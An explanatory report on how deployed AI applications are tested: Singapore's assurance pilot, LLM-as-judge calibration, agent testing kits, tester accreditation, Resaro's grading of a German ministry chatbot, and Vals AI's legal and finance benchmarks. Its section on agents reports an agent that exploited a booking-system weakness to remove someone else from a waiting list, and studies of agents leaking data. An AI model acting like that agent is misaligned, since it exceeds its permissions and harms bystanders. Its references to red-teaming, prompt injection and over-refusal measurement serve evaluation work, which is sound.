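Guardrails AI, a San Francisco firm, tested for needless refusals, toxic language and hallucination (false information made up by the model). It simulated about 100 conversations on each topic in the airport's knowledge base, using invented customers with different needs and ways of writing. It then ran each reply through three automated judges. The hallucination judge split the reply into separate claims and checked whether the knowledge base supported each one. The toxic language judge was a publicly available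 detection model, and the refusal judge was a classifier based on examples the firm had observed.

The hallucination judge treats the knowledge base as the truth, so it doesn't catch answers that repeat errors in it. If an airport page gives last year's opening hours and AskMax repeats them, the answer passes. Testing too few conversations can also miss rare faults, since one that occurs in 1% of conversations has about a 37% chance of not appearing in a sample of 100.

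The pilot report measures needless refusal as the percentage of refused requests that AskMax should have answered. This can be misleading when a deployer changes a filter. Suppose AskMax refuses 40 requests, including 10 it should have answered. After the airport tightens the filter, it refuses 100, including 24 it should have answered. The rate falls from 25% to 24%, even though the number of needless refusals more than doubles. Dividing needless refusals by all the requests AskMax should have answered would avoid this problem.

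Tightening a filter will usually reduce harmful replies but increase needless refusals, so a deployer needs to rerun both kinds of test after every change. IMDA's starter kit now recommends checking whether an application has become too cautious whenever testers look for undesirable content or data leaks. The airport planned three phases of work with PRISM Eval: a first measurement, improvements and a second measurement. The case study includes no results from any phase, so readers can't tell how the airport balanced harmful replies against needless refusals or whether AskMax improved.

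Testing took about 50 hours of the airport's time and 50 of PRISM Eval's, plus about a week for the chatbot's developer to connect the two systems. Some of that time went on rewriting scripts after PRISM Eval upgraded its platform halfway through. Guardrails AI shifted its testing to new areas when it saw patterns in the early conversations. This is a good way to find faults, but it makes the final failure rates harder to interpret as an estimate of what ordinary travellers would encounter.

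### Checking facts in anti-money-laundering reports

An application is easier to score when its output is mostly facts. Tookitaki sells software that banks use to spot possible money laundering. Its assistant, FinMate, writes a short account of each alert for the bank's investigators and answers their questions about it. A wrong name or amount could lead an investigator to the wrong decision. The AI Verify Foundation's case study describes how Resaro tested FinMate in the pilot.

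Resaro made up the data behind each alert, so it knew what the written account of it should contain. FinMate wrote the account, and a language model then extracted the facts from it. Ordinary code compared these with the original data, checking values such as dates and amounts directly and using a measure of text similarity for the rest. The language model only had to find the facts, not judge the quality of the account, which left less room for bad judgement. It could still miss a fact, and Resaro had to write special code to handle FinMate's changing formats.

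The two main measures were precision, the share of the facts in the account that are correct, and recall, the share of the required facts that the account gives correctly. Suppose an alert contains 20 facts and FinMate's account gives 16 of them, 15 correctly. Precision is 15 out of 16, or 94%, and recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%. An investigator reading the account would find little wrong with it, even though a quarter of the facts in the alert would be missing or misstated.

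Resaro tested FinMate on 400 alerts. Half were in English and varied in how many people they involved, and 100 were in Mandarin. Resaro deliberately corrupted the data in the other 100 with misspelt names, negative ages and contradictory fields. FinMate could repeat a negative age, leave it out or point out the error, and it isn't obvious which it should do. One lesson in the case study is that developers should give such a system explicit instructions for handling bad data.

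Another 300 queries tested the part of FinMate that answers questions. Some were attempts at misuse, such as asking for another customer's personal details or for tips on closing alerts automatically. The risk came from bank employees who already had access to the system, so Resaro based these attempts on breaches of normal anti-money-laundering policy.

The work took about 120 hours of Resaro's time and 30 of Tookitaki's. Direct costs came to about 290 Singapore dollars. Another company provided the language models free, but by the case study's estimate they would have cost only about $6 at market prices. Nearly all the expense of a test like this is skilled labour, much of it spent on making realistic data.

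The test ran on Tookitaki's own systems with invented alerts, because no client data was available. The results show a bank buying FinMate that the software can handle plausible cases, but the bank would have to test it again to find out how well it handles the bank's own records.

Changi General Hospital had real records to work with. Its application summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up checks for each patient. Softserve, the tester, first compared the final summary with an expert's version, then added two checks inside the application. One compared the facts the model extracted with the expert's list. The other ran those facts through the decision tree in the medical guidelines and compared the result with the application's recommendation. If the recommendation is wrong, these checks show whether the application misread the report or misapplied the guidelines. They can also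 catch a correct recommendation based on a wrong fact, which a test of the final output would miss.

### Using a language model as the judge

Many answers cannot be checked against a list of facts. A tester may want to know whether an email breaks the rules on investment advice or whether a joke would offend a religious group. People can judge this, but they are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model instead, a method known as LLM as judge. The tester writes a prompt that sets out the criteria, sometimes with examples of good answers. The model then reads each question and answer and returns a score.

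Language models scored outputs in 13 or 14 of the pilot's 17 applications, and people also scored outputs in 13 or 14. (The foundation's text and table differ by one on both counts.) Nine or ten applications used fixed rules, five used measures of text similarity and four used smaller models. In many cases, people scored outputs partly to check the language model's scoring.

This checking is called calibration. Experts first have to agree on what a good answer is, which can take longer than expected. Shahul E.S. of Ragas, a firm that advised participants in the pilot, suggests assessing one to three qualities for each kind of answer and asking experts to explain their marks, because the explanations can go into the judge's prompt. The experts and the judge then score the same sample of answers, and the tester looks at where they disagree, rewrites the prompt and tries again. Guardrails AI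 needed three or four rounds for AskMax, and afterwards its staff reviewed a sample of conversations from every topic.

The overall rate of agreement with experts is a poor guide to whether the judge is ready. Suppose experts mark 200 answers and fail 20 of them. A judge that passed everything would agree with the experts 90% of the time but catch none of the bad answers. A judge that caught 15 of the 20 bad answers and wrongly failed nine good ones would agree 93% of the time, only slightly more. Testers need to count missed faults and false alarms separately. They should also try the finished judge on answers not used to write its prompt, or they will overestimate how good it is.

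Sometimes the fault is in the question the tester gives the judge. One example in the pilot report is "faithfulness", a common measure of whether an answer sticks to its sources. It can mean that the sources support the answer or only that they don't contradict it. If a chatbot tells a traveller that a lounge has showers, and the airport's documents don't mention showers, the answer fails on the first meaning and passes on the second. Standard scores for summaries can also give every point equal weight, so a summary of a colonoscopy report might score well even with the wrong number of polyps, which could make it useless to a doctor.

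Other faults come from the model. IMDA warns that a judge may give different scores to the same answer on different runs, tends to favour long answers and may itself lack the understanding that the tester is looking for in the application. Leigh Bates, a partner at PwC, adds in the pilot report that a judge may be biased if it comes from the same family of models as the application, although PwC had not seen this in its own tests. It can also be hard to tell why a judge gave a particular score.

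Human assessment can produce statistically meaningful results, although Bates argues that this is nearly impossible. Experts who marked 400 answers and failed 5% of them would know the failure rate to within about two percentage points. But they could not mark 27,000 replies to hostile prompts, or every answer a chatbot gives after launch. For many applications, it is sensible to let the judge score everything and have experts keep checking a sample. The experts' time is then the scarce resource, and according to the pilot report, companies underestimated how much of it they would need.

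### Testing agents

An AI agent can take actions such as sending a message or changing a record. Only three of the pilot's 17 applications used a language model to direct such actions. By October 2026, agents had caused enough trouble that IMDA published a separate starter kit for testing them. *Singapore launches new tool kit to help firms test AI agents*, in The Straits Times, reports examples that IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave at the launch. In one, a user in Australia asked an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list.

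That agent could well have passed a test of its final result, so under the new kit, testers should also examine how it got there, including which tools it used, what information it opened, what it decided and whether it stayed within its permissions. CNA's *Singapore forms task force to strengthen defences against AI-enabled cyber threats* lists the four steps: identify the risks, design realistic tests, analyse the logs, then keep monitoring and retesting. The second and third steps are harder than they are for a chatbot. The tester has to build working copies of the tools, since testing an agent on a real booking system could harm real people, and the deployer has to keep detailed logs. Four teams in the pilot had already struggled because the application did not record its intermediate steps.

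Government researchers have reached similar conclusions. The UK AI Security Institute concluded from a testing exercise that the steps an agent takes matter as much as the outcome, and that its written reasoning can reveal unsafe thinking even when the outcome is harmless. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) gave three agents 12 ordinary office and customer-service tasks to see whether they would leak data. None of the three completed every task both correctly and safely, even though nobody was attacking them. Twelve tasks are too few to estimate how often such agents leak data at work, but the results show that red teaming alone would miss failures that happen without an attack.

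IMDA consulted more than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, on the kit and plans to keep revising it. Like the earlier kit, it is voluntary.

### Accrediting the testers

A company that wants a test has to choose a tester. Participants in the pilot, several of them testing firms, asked for an accreditation scheme and for standards that would lead two testers to the same result on the same system. The pilot could not show how much testers' results would differ on the same system, because AskMax was the only application with two testers that ran separate published tests, and they used different methods on mostly different risks.

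AI Verify Foundation announced its accreditation scheme for AI testers in May 2026 and launched it on 14 October. The foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria. A firm must prove that it can carry out the tests it offers, and the foundation checks this against guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit. The firm also needs a relevant track record, sound finances, enough capacity to do the work and a commitment to do business in Singapore. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months.

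The first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan, all of which took part in the pilot. Advai and Ernst & Young also expressed interest in May but are not on the list. They may not have applied yet, so this does not show that they failed.

British officials decided against accrediting firms first because there were few standards to judge them by. Singapore wrote its own guidelines first and is now trying to turn them into an international standard. Enterprise Singapore, a government agency, describes a proposed standard on benchmarking and red teaming, ISO/IEC 42119-8, that builds on the starter kit. Until something like it exists, Singapore's accreditation shows that a firm can follow methods the government considers good, but not that another accredited firm would find the same faults.

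Buyers could also assume the label means more than it does. Ng explained at the launch that the foundation recognises each firm only for specific kinds of testing (AsiaOne, *'No single safeguard is sufficient'*, 2026). A bank that wants a firm to test its chatbot by attacking it would need to check that the firm's accreditation covers such attacks. The foundation also warns that accreditation does not mean the systems a firm tests are safe, and that a test does not cover later changes to a system. The bank remains responsible for deciding whether to launch the chatbot.

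The published criteria cover competence and business stability, but not how a firm should handle a client that dislikes its findings. Accreditation is free, so the foundation earns no fees by approving more firms. But it wants the market to grow, and it offers accredited firms introductions to customers. The foundation can drop a weak tester at the yearly renewal. To do this well, it would need to know whether the firm's past tests had missed serious faults, but under the sandbox's rules it does not normally see the results.

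## A German ministry's test of its public chatbot

Resaro, one of the first five testing firms that Singapore accredited, has a second head office in Munich. In early 2026 it tested a chatbot for the Interior Ministry of Baden-Württemberg, a state in south-west Germany, so that the minister could decide whether to launch it. For years the ministry had published its crime figures as a PDF of several hundred pages. It now wanted citizens to be able to ask the chatbot about them.

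Partnership on AI and Resaro describe the test in a joint paper, which Resaro led. The text mentions only "a major German state", but a figure caption names it. The chatbot is almost certainly Poli, which the Baden-Württemberg interior ministry's police magazine, *Die Polizei-Zeitschrift Baden-Württemberg* (2026), presents as the main feature of a new website, sicher-bw.de.

Like Changi Airport's AskMax, the chatbot searches a collection of documents and has a language model write an answer from what it finds. This design is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

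Any wrong number the chatbot gave would be an official one, and the state was weeks away from an election. If the chatbot understated crime, the minister could appear to be using it to campaign. The ministry also ran the state's task force against disinformation, which supported events for voters before the election, according to a ministry newsletter, Innenministerium Baden-Württemberg's *Verleihung des Bevölkerungsschutz-Ehrenzeichens* (2026). Invented crime statistics would therefore have been especially awkward for the ministry.

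### From a question to a grade

Resaro's method, the AI Solutions Quality Index, is a list of questions about one kind of application. Resaro calls these questions quality indicators, and the tester answers each with a grade from A to E.

The work starts with requirements, in which the people who will run, use and be accountable for the application define what "good" means. This can be difficult even for official statistics. Pointner's regional news report *Kriminalität im Ländle sinkt* gives two figures for the fall in offences in 2025: 5.7% excluding violations of immigration law and 6.1% including them. If a citizen asks how much crime fell, both answers are right, so the ministry has to decide whether the chatbot should give one, both or an explanation. The tester has no reference answer to mark against until the ministry decides.

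The problem is worse with broader questions. If asked whether the state is getting safer, a chatbot could report the overall fall in crime and leave out domestic violence, which reached a ten-year high. Every sentence would be true, but a ministry facing an election might reasonably count the answer as a failure.

The ministry's test used twelve indicators covering factual accuracy, robustness, safety, security and efficiency. Robustness meant how well the chatbot copes with odd spelling, repeated questions and questions outside its subject. Safety included bias and stereotypes, an obvious worry for a chatbot that discusses crime. Security included prompt injection, in which someone plants text that makes the system follow an outsider's instructions.

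The recommended number of indicators has fallen from about two dozen in Hallensleben's *AI Solutions Quality Index (ASQI)* (2025) to around fifteen in the 2026 paper. A minister can take in a shorter list more easily, but each grade then has to cover more. If one robustness grade covers both spelling mistakes and off-topic questions, good results on the first can hide bad results on the second.

The paper also calls for each indicator to be independent of the others, so that high accuracy can't conceal low robustness. Whether the indicators are independent depends on how the tester calculates them. Suppose one chatbot answers 90% of normally spelt questions correctly and 81% of misspelt ones, while another manages 60% and 57%. The first keeps 90% of its accuracy on misspelt questions, and the second keeps 95%. If robustness is the share of accuracy kept, the second chatbot gets the better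 robustness grade, although it is worse at both kinds of question. This measure does separate robustness from accuracy, but a reader who looks at only one grade will be misled.

Resaro then links every indicator to tests that software can run, using something observable as a proxy for the quality being assessed. For data protection, a test might check whether personal data appears in the chatbot's answers. Automation lets the ministry repeat the tests whenever the chatbot or its documents change. The tests should also use realistic questions and a set-up close to the one the public will use.

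The table below shows how one indicator might work, using invented wording and thresholds. The question for the minister is "How reliably does the chatbot give the correct figure when the official statistics contain it?" The test has 400 questions with known answers.

| Grade | What the minister reads | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|
| A | Almost never wrong | At least 99% correct |
| B | Rarely wrong | 97% to just under 99% |
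| C | Occasionally wrong | 93% to just under 97% |
| D | Often wrong | 85% to just under 93% |
| E | Too unreliable to use | Below 85% |

If the chatbot gets 384 of the 400 questions right, it scores 96% and earns a C. Four more right answers would have earned it a B. With 400 questions, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the chatbot's true accuracy could easily fall in either band. The grade doesn't show how close the result was, which a minister choosing between launch and delay ought to know. If citizens asked 10,000 such questions before the election, a chatbot with 96% accuracy would answer about 400 of them with a wrong figure.

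Resaro does not add the grades into a total. The paper compares doing so to "adding up apples and oranges". Another of its cases, a test of software that looks for abnormalities in chest X-rays, shows why keeping the grades separate is sensible. If 50 of 1,000 X-rays show an abnormality, and the software misses 20 of those but gets everything else right, it is 98% accurate but has missed 40% of the patients who needed attention. Resaro compared the actual software with a practising radiologist and looked for the setting that best balanced missed findings against false alarms.

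The test gives no overall grade, so somebody has to decide whether a B for accuracy makes up for a D for security. In Baden-Württemberg that was the minister's decision, which seems right, because a testing firm should not decide how much risk a government takes with the public's trust. But the minister should set the lowest acceptable grades before seeing the results, as IMDA also advises in Singapore. This matters more when a launch date is close. The paper explains that deployers can set their own acceptance criteria, but not whether or when the ministry did.

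### What the public learned

The ministry received the twelve grades, which formed the core of the recommendation to the minister. Its staff could also open individual tests, down to a single question, to see where the chatbot reached its limits and judge whether those cases mattered. This is a good arrangement because staff who know the crime statistics can spot a serious error that a general tester would score as minor.

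Neither Resaro nor the ministry appears to have published the grades. The paper reproduces some of the indicators with their possible answers, but not the ones the chatbot received. It also leaves out the number of test questions, the price, and whether anyone fixed faults before the launch.

Resaro's account of the test is also the only one. The ministry's magazine article quotes the two officials behind the website, one of whom mentions an ambitious timetable and new problems with data protection, IT security and especially AI. The article calls the site reliable but doesn't mention Resaro or a test. Euro Security's *Police crime statistics for 2025* (2026), a trade-press report from 19 February, describes the chatbot as a way to make sense of the figures and doesn't mention a test either.

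The paper claims that the results gave the minister a solid basis for the decision, and that the chatbot has performed "in line with expectations" since. The first claim is plausible, because the minister had twelve plain-language grades with supporting evidence, far more than most chatbot buyers have. The second is nearly impossible to assess, because the ministry launched the chatbot with a C for accuracy and would have expected some wrong answers.

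Resaro had reasons to be lenient and reasons to be strict. A favourable result helped bring about a launch that Resaro could write about, and a ministry is a valuable reference when selling to other governments. But if the chatbot had embarrassed the minister during the campaign, officials would have asked who tested it. That risk probably mattered more to a firm that wants to keep working for governments, though nothing public shows how Resaro handled these competing incentives.

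### A legal research tool with the wrong sources

Resaro is more candid about another test. The customer ran a legal research platform and had added a RAG system that answers lawyers' questions from national case law and legislation. This was probably the legal tool Resaro tested in Singapore's sandbox. Resaro checked how good the tool's answers were, whether it leaked confidential information, and whether it gave the same answer when a lawyer repeated or reworded a question.

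Resaro measured the quality of answers by their correctness and faithfulness. To calculate these, a tester breaks each answer into separate claims. Correctness is the share of claims in a reference answer that also appear in the tool's answer. Faithfulness is the share of claims in the tool's answer that the retrieved documents support.

Suppose an expert's reference answer to a question about unfair dismissal contains eight claims. The tool finds two judgments and writes an answer with five claims. The judgments support all five, so faithfulness is five out of five, or 100%. But the tool never found the leading case, so its answer includes only three of the expert's eight claims, and correctness is three out of eight, or about 38%.

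The two measures can also move in opposite directions. Suppose the language model reproduces the leading case from its training data and adds two more of the expert's claims, with no retrieved document to support them. Correctness rises to five out of eight, or about 63%, while faithfulness falls to five out of seven, or about 71%. The answer is more complete, but the lawyer can't check the new claims against the sources the tool found, and would have no easy way to tell if the model had got the case wrong.

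Correctness resembles recall, which Resaro used in its test of Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant. Faithfulness resembles precision, except that it measures an answer against whatever the search step retrieved rather than against the truth. A tool that accurately summarises an overruled judgment is therefore fully faithful, even though a lawyer who relied on the summary could lose the case.

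The legal tool failed in a similar way. Its high faithfulness score meant that it mostly didn't make things up, so it would have done well in an evaluation that counted only invented claims. But it often missed the most relevant sources in its own database. A lawyer reading one of its answers would have found real authorities, accurately described, and had little reason to suspect that better ones existed.

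By separating the two problems, the engineers could also see that they needed to improve the search, because a better language model would have done little for a tool that was retrieving the wrong judgments. A tester can measure the search step by asking experts to list the best sources for each question and counting how many the tool retrieves. Resaro does not report its scores, so readers can't tell how often the search failed or how much it improved afterwards.

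To test consistency, Resaro repeated questions exactly, then tried versions with typos, synonyms and a different tone. It checked whether the answers stayed the same and whether they were correct, as PwC did in its test for Standard Chartered.

Resaro reported a serious fault in the legal tool, whose operator it does not name, but none in the ministry's chatbot, whose owner readers can identify. Two cases are too few to show a policy, and the ministry's chatbot may have done well. But any testing firm that relies on its clients' goodwill has an incentive to report serious faults only when readers can't identify the client.

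The same fault could affect a chatbot for crime statistics. If someone asks about burglaries in Stuttgart and the search step fetches the figures for the whole state, the model can copy them correctly and still mislead the reader. The paper lists factual accuracy among the ministry's indicators but does not mention a separate grade for retrieval. Staff who looked for the problem might have found it in the detailed results.

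### Governments as customers

Residents of Baden-Württemberg can't switch to another interior ministry if its chatbot is poor, as a bank's customers might switch banks. They can vote the government out, but to judge it they need to know how it behaves. A public buyer therefore has a reason to publish test results that doesn't apply to a company. The ministry promotes its website as a way to counter false information, so publishing the twelve grades would have fit that aim. It could have done so while withholding the details of any successful attack.

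A reasonable argument against publishing the grades is that an opposition party could have turned a single C into a campaign slogan, and officials who expect that may ask for easier indicators next time. New York's bias-audit law requires publication, which has led some organisations to avoid the test or hide the report. Releasing the grades after the election would have met part of this objection, but by then many citizens would have used the chatbot without knowing how reliable it was.

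Governments also have to follow stricter purchasing rules than companies. A company can choose a chatbot because its managers liked the demonstration, but a public body usually has to state its requirements in advance and treat all bidders alike. Hallensleben argues that buyers struggle to do this for AI because there is no agreed way to measure its quality.

The issue of the police magazine that introduces Poli also describes how the ministry's police acquire vehicles and uniforms. Innenministerium Baden-Württemberg reports that they are leasing 970 vehicles after a Europe-wide tender. Before awarding contracts for new uniforms, the police had patrol officers wear them for several weeks and passed the officers' comments to the manufacturers. The chatbot, by contrast, was tested just before launch, when a bad result could delay the launch or lead to repairs, but it was too late to pick a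 better product without starting again.

Quality grades could let a ministry run such tests earlier, while it is still choosing a supplier. Its call for bids might require at least a B for accuracy and a C for robustness, and the same firm would then test every finalist. Officials would not need to be engineers to write these requirements. Tech Edition's *Resaro and Partnership on AI push for practical AI quality assurance* describes a session in Singapore in May 2026 where about 45 practitioners, some from the public sector, drew up indicators for real uses of AI. To rank the bids, however, the buyer has to decide how much each grade counts, which produces something close to the total score that Resaro's method avoids.

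Partnership on AI also wants governments to include assurance requirements in their procurement and funding rules, which would create demand for testing well beyond what they commission themselves. If each vendor has to supply a report with its bid, the vendor will choose and pay the firm that writes it, as employers do in New York. A ministry that commissions the test itself, as Baden-Württemberg did, avoids this conflict of interest but has to find the money and expertise.

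A public buyer should also be wary of tying its tenders to one firm's method. The ministry's test ran on Resaro's own platform, and Resaro will gain if governments adopt its index. The firm is preparing the index for standardisation at ETSI, a European standards body, and its chief trust officer, Hallensleben, chairs CEN-CENELEC JTC21, a European committee on AI standards. A public standard would let competitors use the index too, and Resaro has already released open-source software for running such tests. OECD's *Resaro AI Solutions Quality Index Engineer (ASQI Engineer)*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, explains that organisations can use the software with indices they write themselves. The OECD does not vet the tools it lists, so the entry is no evidence of quality.

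Secrecy is a bigger obstacle in defence, which is one of Resaro's main markets. A military buyer may not be able to reveal what a system does, let alone where it fails, and it can only hire testers with the right security clearance. Other buyers then learn nothing from the test, and outsiders can't judge the tester.

The US Department of Defense has nonetheless disclosed some of its purchases. In February 2024, Scale AI announced a one-year contract with the department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to develop ways of testing language models for military work, such as organising the findings of after-action reports. Scale also sold the military an AI platform, so it was helping to design tests that might later be applied to its own product. This is less of a problem for a ministry that hires a firm specialising in testing, such as Resaro.

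In January 2025 the same office announced the results of a red-teaming exercise that the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran on chatbots for military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and health analysts reported over 800 possible vulnerabilities and biases. That count is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts they made or how serious the faults were, but the department did at least disclose that the test had found problems. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute has used Faculty, now part of Accenture, to help test models.

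## Vals AI's tests of legal and financial AI tools

A law firm choosing a research tool needs to compare several products, but it would be wasteful for every firm to run the same comparison. Vals AI, a San Francisco company founded in 2024, runs such comparisons and publishes many of the results. It mostly ranks language models on professional tasks in fields such as law, finance and software, but in 2025 it also tested finished products for lawyers.

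### Who pays Vals

Vals grew quickly in 2026. Its staff went from eight to 25 in less than a year, according to the business news site Inc. Russia, and it planned to hire another 10 to 15 people. In August it raised $40 million at a valuation of $400 million, in a round led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Krishnan (2026), who co-founded Vals and runs it, wrote in the announcement, *Series A*, that revenue had grown eightfold compared with the whole of 2025 and that the number of customers had doubled. Krishnan did not give the revenue or the number of customers, so the growth may be from a small base. LMArena (2026), a rival that ranks models using feedback from the public, reported a run rate of more than $30 million a year.

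Model developers pay Vals to test their models. Krishnan compares this to students paying the College Board to sit the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The comparison is fair in that the College Board is paid whatever score a student gets. But the College Board has so many customers that it can disappoint any one of them without much harm, whereas only a few companies build leading models, and losing one could hurt Vals badly.

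Companies that use AI pay too. *Vals AI Benchmark Fragmentation Risk*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, explains that Vals charges for private test suites and live scoring, and that its free public rankings build the trust that sells them. Some software vendors may also be customers. In its October 2025 legal study, Vals disclosed a customer relationship with at least one of the four companies whose products it tested, but didn't say which. OpenAI was one of the four, so the customers could have included a frontier lab, a legal software vendor or both.

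Law firms supplied questions for that study, but there is no public evidence that they paid for it. No public source names a bank as a Vals customer. Vals has done work for the US Department of Commerce and recently started a programme for federal agencies. One of its new investors, NextLadder Ventures, also co-published two of its benchmarks in November 2026.

It is not possible to establish how Vals's revenue divides among these groups, whether it depends on one or two large customers, or whether vendors paid to enter the legal studies. A reader therefore can't tell how much Vals would lose by publishing a bad score. (Accenture's evaluators inside Anthropic raise the question of who should pay instead.)

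### How an industry benchmark is made

First, people who do the job list its tasks, write realistic questions and set out what a good answer must contain. For a question about a company's debt, that might be the right figure, the filing it comes from and the correct calculation. The tester then gives every model the same questions, instructions and tools, and a person or another language model marks the answers. Software records how long each answer took and what it cost.

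Finance Agent, a Vals benchmark of research tasks for financial analysts, shows why cost and speed matter. The table lists six models from the 19 November 2026 ranking in Vals AI's *Finance Agent Leaderboard and Methodology*.

| Rank | Model | Accuracy | Cost per test | Time per test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 69.47% | $4.83 | 3 min 28 s |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Neon | 68.56% | $5.85 | 20 min 32 s |
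| 3 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.85% | $8.91 | 33 min |
| 6 | Inkling 2 Small | 67.54% | $0.18 | 4 min 56 s |
| 18 | Muse Ember | 63.83% | $0.06 | 1 min 29 s |
| 27 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 60.75% | $7.98 | 37 min 38 s |

Inkling 2 Small is less than two points behind the leader in accuracy and costs about one twenty-seventh as much. A bank that ran 10,000 such tasks a month would pay about $1,800 instead of $48,300. Whether the extra accuracy is worth $46,500 a month depends on what the bank does with the answers, and the bank needs the cost figures as well as the accuracy scores to decide.

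Rankings for one industry can also differ a lot from general ones. On 6 October, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* put GPT-6 Astra at 63.13% and Kimi K3 at 50.30% on an index that covers many kinds of work. The two models are less than half a point apart on Finance Agent. A bank that chose GPT-6 Astra based on the general index would pay about four times as much per task as it would for Kimi K3, with almost no gain in accuracy.

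### Why the questions stay private

Public benchmark questions can end up in a model's training data. The model may then answer correctly because it has seen the questions before, so a high score is weak evidence of how it would handle new ones. Vals ranks models on LegalBench, a set of public legal tasks, as well as on its own tests. On 1 October, the top three models on LegalBench scored between 88.3% and 88.6%, according to Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*. It is unclear from these scores whether the models are very good at the tasks or had seen many of them before.

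Vals keeps the questions for its own benchmarks private to avoid this. The protection isn't perfect, because when Vals tests a model that runs on a developer's servers, the developer receives the questions and could in principle store them.

Privacy also means that readers can't check whether the questions resemble real work, whether the reference answers are right, or whether paying customers get extra help. In the 2025 legal study, two questions told the products to search the law of the wrong jurisdiction, and the testers noticed only after collecting the answers. They reran one question and dropped the other. To its credit, Vals reported the errors, but outsiders could not have found them without seeing the questions.

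A tester can reduce how much others must take on trust by publishing samples, as Vals does, or by splitting the questions and keeping one part private. Vals's November 2026 benchmark of legal help for the public has 504 scenarios, and Vals keeps half of them private for validation. If a model did much better on the other half, that would suggest it had trained on those scenarios.

### The legal research study

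Vals AI's fullest public comparison of finished products is the October 2025 *Vals Legal AI Report* (*VLAIR*), which covers legal research. Law firms including Reed Smith and Paul Weiss contributed 200 questions about American law, with reference answers and the sources a good answer should cite. Vals asked ChatGPT and three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) each question at least three times in July 2025, with no follow-up.

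For comparison, lawyers from a US firm answered the same questions over two weeks. They could use any research tool except generative AI and took about 23 minutes per question, according to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each answer without knowing who or what had written it, and a third reviewer checked every score of zero.

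The markers scored answers on accuracy (50% of the total), whether they cited valid and relevant law, called authoritativeness (40%), and whether a lawyer could send them to a client as they stood, called appropriateness (10%). The human lawyers scored 71%, 68% and 60% on these criteria, for a total of about 69%. The four AI products scored between 74% and 78%, with Counsel Stack the highest.

ChatGPT matched the specialist products on accuracy, at 80%. It scored six points lower on authoritativeness, probably because the specialist products search curated legal databases while ChatGPT searches the open web. A firm that always checks sources itself might not think a specialist product is worth the price for that difference.

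The differences between the products are too small to rank them with much confidence. If markers had scored 200 answers as right or wrong, a result of 80% would have a margin of error of five to six points. Giving partial marks and asking every product the same questions narrow this somewhat, but a lead of one or two points could easily be luck. The nine-point lead over the lawyers on accuracy is less likely to be luck.

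Some of the published figures are hard to reconcile. Vals reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 150 of the 200 questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers won by an average of nine points where they did better. Those numbers imply an overall lead of about 21 points for the AI products, but the actual lead was about seven. Vals may have calculated the margins in some other way, but an outsider can't check this without the score for each question.

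The lawyers' score also partly reflects how they write. When asked whether the Federal Trade Commission has power over non-profit organisations, they gave the general rule without explaining the exceptions and scored 18%, while the AI products scored 80% or more. On a question about selling through an unlicensed "broker", the lawyers understood that it concerned securities and scored 100%, while some of the AI products treated it as a question about property. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that the lawyers had no supervising partner to send weak answers back. Most firms would have a lawyer use the tool and check its work, but Vals did not test that combination.

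### Vendors that stay out or withdraw

Vals tests a legal product only with the vendor's approval, and the vendor can withdraw before publication. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis, two of the biggest legal research companies, did not enter the October study. Another legal research company, vLex, entered and then withdrew, saying that the benchmark was not designed for enterprise tools. According to Artificial Lawyer, at least one large vendor took part and then didn't want its results shown. This may have been vLex.

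LexisNexis had also entered Vals's first legal study, published in February 2025, which compared four other vendors' products on tasks such as summarising documents. Law360's *Harvey Leads In Benchmarking Study Against Human Lawyers* reports that LexisNexis withdrew from every task except legal research. Vals then moved legal research into the separate October study, which LexisNexis did not join, so its product has no published score in either study.

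Vendors can change a study's apparent result by withdrawing their products. Suppose six products score 82%, 80%, 78%, 70%, 64% and 58%, and human lawyers score 74%. The products average 72%, slightly below the lawyers. If the two weakest vendors withdraw, the remaining four average 77.5%, and the study appears to show that AI outperforms lawyers. Every published score is still correct, but the average no longer represents the products on the market.

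The same thing can happen when all the products are equally good. Suppose three products would each score 75% in the long run, but on this set of questions they score 71%, 75% and 79% by chance. If the vendor that scored 71% withdraws, the published average rises from 75% to 77%.

This bias is likely in the October study, but nobody outside Vals and the vendors can measure it. A vendor might also withdraw after a good score. Artificial Lawyer suggests that large brands have more to lose from a comparison, even if they fall short by only 1%. A buyer choosing between Alexi and Midpage can still make some use of their scores, but the conclusion that AI products outperform lawyers applies only to the four products that stayed in the study.

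Vendors that do well have an incentive to publicize their results. Alexi advertises that "in a year when many chose not to be tested, Alexi did and excelled". Vals AI's page on its own website, *Alexi*, lists seven strengths and no weaknesses. It describes the product's 80% accuracy as "top-tier", although that was the average. Thomson Reuters has built its own benchmark for its own product. *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change* (Alexander, 2026) describes a test in which experienced attorneys reviewed the product's work on 50 complex tasks. A vendor that runs its own benchmark chooses the questions as well as whether to publish the results.

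Vals's model rankings should suffer less from withdrawals, because Vals can buy access to most models as any customer would. But developers can still choose which results to advertise. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) describes how press releases and company blog posts, which highlight chosen benchmarks, have largely replaced peer-reviewed papers as the way developers establish what their models can do.

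Vals could require vendors to agree to publication before they see their scores, or at least name those that withdraw. But fewer vendors would probably enter, and Vals needs vendors' cooperation to connect to their products. A study of two willing vendors might be even less useful to buyers than a study of four.

### Is accuracy a measure of risk?

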